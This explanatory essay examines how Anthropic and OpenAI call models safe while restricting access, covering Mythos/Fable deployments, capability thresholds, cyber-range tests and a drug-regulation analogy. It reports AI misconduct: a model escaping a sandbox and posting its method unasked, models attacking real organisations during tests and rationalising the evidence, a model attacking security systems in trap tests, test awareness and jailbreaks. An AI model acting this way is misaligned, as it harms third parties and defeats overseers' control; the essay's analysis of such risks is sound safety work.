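# Calling an AI model safe while restricting who may use it

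## What does it mean to call a model safe and still restrict it?

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released a model named Claude Fable 5 to its general customers and described it as "safe for general use". On the same day it released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved organisations. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 has some of the protections lifted, as Anthropic explained in the launch announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the technical document that accompanies a release, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In context, this means real help for well-funded groups that want chemical or biological weapons.

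Anthropic therefore described the same trained system, on the same day, as fit for any paying customer and too dangerous to hand out freely. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI also restricts its models with strong hacking skills, giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Whether both of Anthropic's statements can be true depends on what each one describes, and working that out requires defining some terms.

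### Models, deployments and how they go wrong

A model is the trained AI system itself, in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. A deployment is a model together with the protections around it, the people who may use it and the setting in which they use it. Similarly, paracetamol tablets in a supermarket and a paracetamol drip on a hospital ward contain the same molecule, but a regulator can approve small packets of tablets for general sale while restricting the intravenous form to trained staff. People don't take that restriction as a sign that the drug itself is unsafe.

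Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. Misalignment is behavior by the model itself that departs from what its developer or user intends. A getaway driver misuses a car that works perfectly. Misalignment is more like cruise control that speeds the car up when the driver sets it to slow down, which is a fault no matter who is driving.

The June release illustrates these distinctions. Findings about alignment mostly apply wherever the same weights are used, but the risk of misuse depends a good deal on how the model is deployed. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception and found about as little as in Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time. It inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. It did not make the same inference about hacking. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored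 far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), while Fable 5, with its protections on, did about as well as Opus 4.8.

Hacking skill is the standard example of a dual-use capability, meaning one that can be used to protect or to harm. To judge how much such a capability matters, developers consider uplift, which is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get elsewhere, for example from a search engine. Reading a novice baker the recipe on a bag of flour gives no uplift, because the novice could read it alone, while a pastry chef who corrects each mistake gives a lot.

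### Limits on answers and limits on people

A safeguard limits what a model will do, no matter who is using it. Developers can build safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. They can also add safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier, which is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as risky.

Developers choose what a system does after it blocks a request. Many systems refuse to answer. Fable 5 instead uses a fallback, in which a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag, such as some about hacking or biology, and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback, and the company said performance in those sessions was effectively that of Mythos 5.

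A jailbreak is a way around safeguards, such as typing a banned word with a zero in place of the letter "o" to get past a web filter. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful tasks at once. Anthropic conceded at the launch that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

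Access control limits who may use a model without changing the model itself. Trusted access also changes the safeguards, so that people who pass a check get a model with some protections relaxed. Similarly, licensed pest controllers can buy poisons that garden centres will not sell to the public, and the seller expects them to use those poisons to control pests.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos 5.2

In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, out of concern that people would use the full version to produce deceptive text in bulk. Seven years later, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that it was the first model other than GPT-2 to start with no public release at all. In his view, OpenAI had acted on general precaution, without knowing what it had, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific danger,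 that anyone with a credit card could have used the model to find ways into nearly all the world's software.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after using it internally since 24 February. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the software developer Willison (2026) looked up what appeared to be the fix in OpenBSD's public records and found that the surrounding code was about that old. He also quoted Anthropic's security researchers, who reported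 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they reran the experiment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the decision against general release largely to these skills. It also calls the model the "best-aligned of any model that we have trained to date", so the puzzle had already arisen in April, before Fable 5 existed. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic was using its judgement rather than applying a written threshold.

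Approved users got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools, and its terms restricted the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's eleven launch partners were the large technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

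On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had access. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

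A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to those who already had Mythos Preview. It also promised a small number of biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the hacking safeguards still on. In the announcement, Anthropic calls that version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another, which suggests that the names refer to sets of settings more than to separate systems. US export controls interrupted access to both models in June, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported their return on 1 July.

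Later versions kept the split. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went on general release on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable's safeguards allow the company "to make it available to all users". In practice, "all users" means customers on a paid plan, from individual subscribers to large firms, and developers who build on the model. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

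Access has widened since April, when the approved users were about fifty organisations. Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers. Glasswing's members move into the highest, while the lowest is open to individuals as well as organisations and includes Mythos 5.2. Independent researchers and bug hunters can apply for the lowest tier by showing government identification and describing their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.

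Approved users may still run into blocks. Their tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the hacking safeguards, and the company prohibits some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, at every tier. Gangwar (2026) slightly oversimplified this in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* by writing that Mythos 5.2 lacks Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

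### Two readings

Someone new to this history may well conclude that Anthropic has contradicted itself by calling Fable 5 safe while restricting Mythos 5, since they are the same model. The two claims do conflict if "safe" describes a model the way "non-toxic" describes a paint. In that case, if Fable 5 is safe, so is Mythos 5, and there is no reason to keep it from anyone. If Mythos 5 is too dangerous for the public, then the public has just received a dangerous model with a filter in front of it.

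One possibility is that the safety claim is false, and the company relaxed its standards because it wanted to sell. The timing gives this some support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Axios pointed out that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in under three months. The June model was not the one Anthropic had held back in April, but it was modestly better at hacking, so the difference doesn't weaken the point.

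In its expansion notice of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was due to greater confidence in the guardrails.

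The two can be partly reconciled. The June notice said it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, and at launch Fable 5's safeguards gave up much of that precision by sending most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. But the notice had also said the safeguards weren't strong enough, and a week is a short time to fix that. More likely, the work was nearly done and the notice was badly worded, though that is a guess.

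The claimed danger may also be false, and the restriction a form of advertising. Willison granted in April that announcing a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he still expected the caution to prove warranted. His evidence came from outside the company. Maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl had recently said that AI-written security reports, once junk, were now bringing them large numbers of real findings.

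On the other reading there is no contradiction, because the statements are about different deployments. "Safe for general use" describes the model with its classifiers on, available to anyone. The restriction applies to the same model with some of those protections off. Anthropic's language mostly supports this reading. It wrote that it had "made" the model safe, and soon added that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage. Its system card describes the two as "two configurations" of one model. What Anthropic did in June was also consistent with its April statement that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had the safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

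The second reading is more natural for anybody who knows how these products work, but it is rather easy to satisfy, because almost any two claims are consistent if they are about different things. It also makes "safe" depend on safeguards that can fail. If someone finds a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's hacking safeguards, they have Mythos 5's hacking abilities without having applied for access. If a thief takes over an approved user's account, the identity check doesn't stop them. A customer who hears only that the model is safe can't know that the claim depends on a filter they will seldom notice, and on how well it withstands attacks.

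## Does restricting a model contradict the claim that it is safe?

Two statements contradict each other only if one affirms what the other denies. A leisure centre doesn't contradict itself when it calls its pool safe but turns away small children who arrive without an adult. "Safe" here means that the water is clean and a lifeguard is on duty, while the rule concerns people who can't swim. The manager would contradict herself if she said the water was clean and then closed the pool because the water was dirty.

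A developer that calls a model safe but keeps it from the public contradicts itself only if both statements are about the same deployment and the reason for the restriction denies what "safe" affirmed. The reason matters because restricting a model, without explanation, is not a claim about its safety. A company that limits a new model because it is short of computing power has not said that the model is dangerous, while a company that limits it because strangers could use it to break into hospital computer systems has said so.

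### Five claims in one word

Developers use "safe" for at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Sometimes "safe" means that the model behaves as its developer and users intend. The evidence comes from tests that give the model a chance to misbehave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one. During an earlier hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and set traps around them to see whether a model would attack the security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model of the summer, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, with its usual safeguards off, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

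Such results are less valuable if a model can detect that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this awareness than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But even perfect evidence that a model behaves well would leave room for a restriction, because it would not show how customers would use the model. The restriction would contradict the claim of safety only if the developer imposed it for fear of what the model might do on its own.

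A developer may instead mean that the model's abilities are below a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger protections. Testers check this by switching off the safeguards and trying to get the most out of the model. If the model reaches the threshold, the claim is false, but falling short is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a better prompt or a bigger budget might have produced a stronger result. Restricting a model below the threshold doesn't contradict the claim, because a developer can add protections before its policy requires them. The developer does contradict itself if it justifies the restriction by citing the ability it said the model lacks.

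Calling a model safe may also mean that its safeguards hold well enough. The evidence for this comes from people and programs that attack them. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for the classifiers and monitoring to catch, so the refusal rate alone can't show whether the whole system is good enough. A developer contradicts itself if it says its safeguards are good enough for everybody and then withholds the safeguarded version because it considers them inadequate. Restricting a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos, is consistent with saying that the safeguards hold.

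A restriction is hardest to reconcile with the claim that the model adds little to the risk from models people already have. If the public can get the same help elsewhere, keeping one model from them achieves almost nothing. To check this claim, testers have to compare the model with its rivals, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading models at hacking in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. The institute warned that this trend did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in hacking ability by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

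Anthropic's June comparison of Fable 5's hacking with that of the older Opus 4.8 was a claim about added risk, and it didn't cover Mythos 5. Such claims also change with time. A restriction that made sense when only one company's model had an ability may make little sense once a freely downloadable model has it too, even if the restricted model hasn't changed.

Lastly, "safe" can mean acceptable for certain users under certain conditions. The restriction is then part of the safety claim, so the two can't contradict each other, and lifting the restriction would make the claim false. The claim needs evidence that the benefits to those users justify the risk and that the conditions hold in practice. Developers can easily neglect to check the conditions, because that takes much longer than writing them down.

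### Whether a model can be safe at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a March 2024 essay that AI safety is not a property of a model, so they would object to most talk of safe models. In their view, a question about safety makes sense only once a context is specified. In phishing, for example, a scammer who wants staff to open an infected attachment needs a polite, convincing email, and so does an office manager sending a harmless one. The wording of the two emails may be identical. The harm lies in the attachment, which the model is never given, so no amount of training can enable it to distinguish the two requests.

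In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) highlighted their claim that a model nobody can misuse is as unlikely as a computer nobody can use for bad things.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. They call this "downstream" safety. Researchers working on the most advanced AI models have mostly studied "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model might do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

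If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, restricting who may use a model is not an admission that it is unsafe. The restriction supplies some of the context that the model lacks, namely who is asking and for what purpose. But their argument also counts against the developers' wording, because nobody can check the claim "this model is safe" unless it specifies a deployment.

A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of the original argument's points but objects to its blanket conclusion that safety is not a model property. It argues that some protections work best on the model and others on the surrounding system or the setting, and that deciding which takes skill. This is sensible, but it addresses where to put the protections more than where the danger is.

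A tougher reply is that some dangers remain when the model is separated from its safeguards. A thief who copies the weights leaves the classifiers, identity checks and monitoring behind on the developer's computers. The thief gets whatever training put into the weights, and can then train the model further until it stops refusing. Publishing the weights has the same effect, but with the developer's consent. In either case, what the model can do without those safeguards matters a great deal, and that is a property of the model itself.

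OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards for the most capable models during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. When OpenAI developed GPT-6 Astra, it encrypted saved copies of the model and isolated its systems more strictly, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the Hugging Face break-in to an unreleased model, so a list of approved customers would not have prevented it.

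Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that theft creates another deployment, with the thief as its only user. That is true, but the developer doesn't choose that deployment. It seems sensible to treat abilities as a property of the model, and risk as dependent on the deployment for as long as the developer controls it. Calling a model "safe for general use" therefore relies on the unstated assumption that nobody steals the weights.

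### GPT-5.6 Sol: below one threshold and above another

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

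A model counts as Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and turn them into working exploits with no human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only the goal.

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol was the most capable. The system card for the preview rates all three High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, and states that none reached Critical. OpenAI had tested Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the software that Google's Chrome browser is built on. Sol found bugs and the building blocks of exploits, but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

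Even so, OpenAI limited the preview at the US government's request. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that at first only those the White House had specifically approved had access.

Sol was "below the company's risk threshold" only in the sense that it fell below the higher of two thresholds. It was above the lower one, which made it a High model, and under OpenAI's rules a High model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. OpenAI also said that thresholds based on benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Because of that uncertainty, and because Sol was a large step up in general, the company chose a phased release as well as stronger safeguards.

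That reasoning is coherent. An engineer can believe that a new bridge will hold and still send the first lorries across one at a time. But OpenAI wrote in the preview's system card that it had put safeguards in place "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks", and it used the same sentence in the card for the full release. If the safeguards were already sufficient in June without any limit on customers, OpenAI's framework gave it no reason to impose one.

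OpenAI may have counted the limit itself among the June safeguards, strengthened the others before the general release in July, or wanted a margin of safety beyond what its rules required. None of these would contradict its claim that the model was safe. But uncertainty about a model explains a slow start better than it explains a customer list approved by the White House, so safety probably doesn't account for the whole restriction.

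OpenAI later gave vetted security workers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version with looser limits. In the company's internal test, it completed 95% of advanced hacking requests, while standard Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. A statement about "GPT-5.6" and hacking therefore means little unless it specifies the version.

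### GPT-6.2 Astra: Critical and on sale

Astra looks like the more blatant contradiction. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its upcoming model being Critical for hacking. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that it was Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a file let the attacker run commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

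Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, calling it the most capable model it had deployed broadly. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both were available from the first day to customers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans and to developers who build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI rates both models Critical for hacking, including Sol, which it presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its model for everyday work.

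Some people had understood the Critical level to mean that a model should not be released. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described it as the level at which models are unsafe. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier revision of the rules, recalled that the original framework had four levels, and took the top one to mean that a developer should stop training and ideally return to an earlier copy of the model. Anyone who understood Critical in this way would have found the release alarming.

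But the rating describes what the model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI was deciding whether to release it with them. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. These had to guard against criminals using the model and against the model acting without permission. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and made it more cautious with accounts that looked risky. It also added monitoring that can stop a task partway through. It then judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

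Ordinary customers get a limited version. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, GPT-6 Astra helped them with defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses but blocked requests to create exploits. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI reserves the more permissive version for approved security users in its trusted-access programme, Daybreak, and still monitors what they do. The Critical rating and the public release are therefore consistent, because the safeguards limit what ordinary customers can do with the model.

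OpenAI's standard gives outsiders little way to check whether its safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of an earlier version, objected that "sufficiently minimize" is almost meaningless, since sufficient protection is by definition enough at any level of danger. It is hard to show that a company has contradicted a standard that vague. While preparing GPT-6.2, OpenAI also found that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks in some respects, which is some reason not to assume the safeguards are sufficient. It adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz considered a partial fix.

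### Outside evidence for the rating

The rating has had an outside check. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one, so the models had to find their own.

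GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

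The pace also surprised the AI Security Institute. In April it had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to fully solve an older range, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for a good while, but models solved it the first time they tried.

The institute says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. They bear on the second condition, a new attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. The support is strong but incomplete. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The models had no passwords, but they didn't have to break in from outside, which is usually part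 of such an attack. The range was also smaller than most company networks, and no security staff were watching it, so the results don't show that the models could succeed against active defenders.

The institute regards the results as a minimum because they show what the models did on one network, not the most they could do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside test, which measured how well the model finds unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The Elite result gives some reason to doubt that the model meets the other Critical condition, which requires success against many well-protected systems. OpenAI's rules require only one of the two conditions, so the rating probably stands.

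The institute's results also support OpenAI's June statement that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets, since Sol failed on Zero Energy. Thesis9 adds the institute's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

None of this shows customers whether the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra is safe. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards against hacking turned off, and said the results don't reflect public use. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had since launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The test is good evidence of the model's abilities, but it didn't measure how well the safeguards work.

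### Restricted medicines

Under American drug law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat a drug as acceptable for certain users under certain conditions. Since 2007 it has been able to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) when a drug needs one for its benefits to outweigh its risks. The strictest kind limits who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. The FDA can impose those limits on an effective drug with a serious side effect if it would otherwise have to refuse approval or withdraw the drug. The limits must be proportionate to the specific risk and must not unduly burden patients, and the FDA must explain publicly how they will reduce the risk.

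Approval and restriction don't compete under this standard. The drug is approvable because of the restriction, and nobody accuses the FDA of contradicting itself.

Fast-acting fentanyl is a good example. It comes in lozenges, tablets and sprays that release the powerful opioid through the lining of the mouth or nose to treat sudden surges of pain in cancer patients. These products are meant only for people who already take opioids around the clock and are tolerant to them. In anyone else, an ordinary dose can stop breathing. From 2012, a single REMS covered all of these products. It required doctors and pharmacies to enrol, and patients treated outside hospital to sign an agreement with their doctor.

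Rollman and colleagues, writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019, examined whether the restriction had held. They used freedom of information law to obtain thousands of pages of FDA documents, including the manufacturers' own assessments of the programme. Between about 35% and 55% of the patients who received these drugs were not used to opioids, although the programme existed to keep the drugs from such patients. In December 2020 the FDA tightened the rules to require doctors to document a patient's tolerance with every prescription for use outside hospital.

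The FDA's position was consistent, but the condition it depended on was not met for perhaps half the patients. Enrolling the doctors established who could write a prescription, but not whether each prescription went to the right patient. A trusted-access programme for AI could fail in the same way if it checked who its users were but not what they did. Anyone assessing such a programme should ask the developer what share of use by approved users stays within the permitted purposes.

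The comparison with drugs has limits. An outside regulator decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, while OpenAI wrote its own framework and its own leaders judge whether a model meets it. A cancer patient who takes fentanyl also accepts most of the risk in return for pain relief, whereas most of the harm from an approved user misusing a hacking model falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

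## Why can the best-aligned model carry the greatest risk?

A list of approved customers addresses misuse more than misalignment, where the model itself does something nobody wanted. Anthropic explains in its documents for Claude Mythos Preview how the risk from misalignment can grow even while a model's behaviour improves.

In the April system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the "best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", but also wrote that it probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

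These statements all compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, so the greatest risk could still be small. But it is odd for the same model to rank highest in both alignment and risk.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic explains the risk by comparing a careful, seasoned mountain guide with a careless novice. Clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide has the skill to take them to the most remote and dangerous parts of the mountains. They may therefore be in more danger than the novice's clients, who stay on the easy slopes.

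A more capable model raises the risk in similar ways. When it misbehaves, it can do more damage, particularly if it is good at hacking. It often works in ways that an ordinary user can't easily follow. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more powerful tools and check on it less, as Anthropic's staff had done with Mythos Preview.

Early versions of the model sometimes did more than they were asked. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it stopped everybody's similar jobs too, despite a specific warning to be careful. Another version was instructed, as part of a test, to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to a researcher. It escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

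Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. It reported that the final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, but said it had seen no further severe incidents.

The comparison is slightly too favorable to the model. A guide's clients can be in danger even if the guide does nothing wrong, because the danger comes mainly from the mountain. In Anthropic's incidents, the model's own conduct was the problem.

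### Rate, severity and use

The expected harm from a model's misbehaviour is roughly the rate of bad actions per task, times the average harm each one does, times the number of tasks. "Best-aligned" describes the rate. The mountain guide example illustrates how the average harm and the number of tasks can increase.

Here is an example with invented figures. An old model carries out a million tasks a month and does something harmful in 10 of them, at an average cost of £1,000 each, so the expected harm is £10,000 a month. Its successor does something harmful in only 2 tasks per million. But it is more capable, so each harmful action costs £4,000 on average, and customers like it more, so they give it 2.5 million tasks a month. That makes 5 harmful actions a month, costing £20,000. The expected harm has doubled because severity and use together rose tenfold, while the rate of harmful actions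 fell only fivefold.

Anthropic has not published the figures needed to complete this calculation for Mythos Preview. In its risk report, it instead described in words how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and, separately, how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. But it reached the same conclusion, that "it is not enough to maintain risk mitigations as capabilities increase". In the invented example, the rate would have to fall tenfold to keep the risk where it was.

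The sum treats a thousand small losses the same as one enormous loss, although people can recover from the small ones and may not recover from the enormous one. It also requires a reliable rate, which is hard to get.

In April, Anthropic had good but imperfect evidence on the rate. Its tests found less than half as much deception in Mythos Preview as in Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. However, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, researchers who examined the model's internal workings found signs that it was privately considering whether it was in a test, which weakens the evidence a little. Mythos Preview was also the best-aligned model on most measures, but not all. In some outside tests where the transcript began with the model apparently already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

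The ranking has since held up on a test that didn't exist in April. In September, Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning, meaning explaining away inconvenient evidence to continue with a task. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, while other Claude models up to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9.

### What fewer users would change

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's hacking skills, not its behaviour. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, but did require it to publish an account of how such a capable new model changed its last assessment of catastrophic risk. Anthropic published that account and concluded that the risk remained low.

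Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that the limited release reduced many risks related to misuse, manipulation and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user). It did not mention reckless actions by the model there.

However, limiting who can use the model does reduce exposure to those actions. Suppose the developer in the invented example admits only customers who account for a tenth of the work. The new model then carries out 250,000 tasks a month, and the expected harm falls from £20,000 to £2,000, even though the model still misbehaves in 2 tasks per million.

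This assumes that approved customers use the model for the same kinds of work as everyone else. Project Glasswing's members maintain software that much of the world relies on, so a mistake there could do far more harm. If the average mistake did ten times as much harm, the whole reduction in risk would disappear.

Approved users may also supervise a model more closely than the public would. Anthropic said that a small pilot with outside partners had produced no reports of serious misbehaviour. That is reassuring, but a small trial will usually miss a rare fault. If a model does something terrible once in a million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it.

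### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which dated from January.

The tests came from an outside partner. In each one, a model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional network. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and the models went on to attack real targets.

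Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It worked out that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into another company's system and stopped when it realised the target was real. Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the test or tried to hide what it had done.

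In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its test and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had explained away the evidence, and conceded that the company had relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

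These incidents also show how much the rate of bad actions depends on the circumstances. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, about one in 23,500. The share was probably higher among runs where the internet connection was open. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in everyday use should be far lower. But a model that behaves very well on average can still behave terribly in a situation its developer didn't think to test.

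That appears to have happened with Mythos 5. Its scores on Anthropic's alignment tests before release were generally close to Mythos Preview's, and the company now accepts that those tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One of Anthropic's decisions probably made the misalignment worse. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. Anthropic released the version without those exercises because employees found it much more usable and the alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. Fable 5 probably has the same tendencies behind its safeguards.

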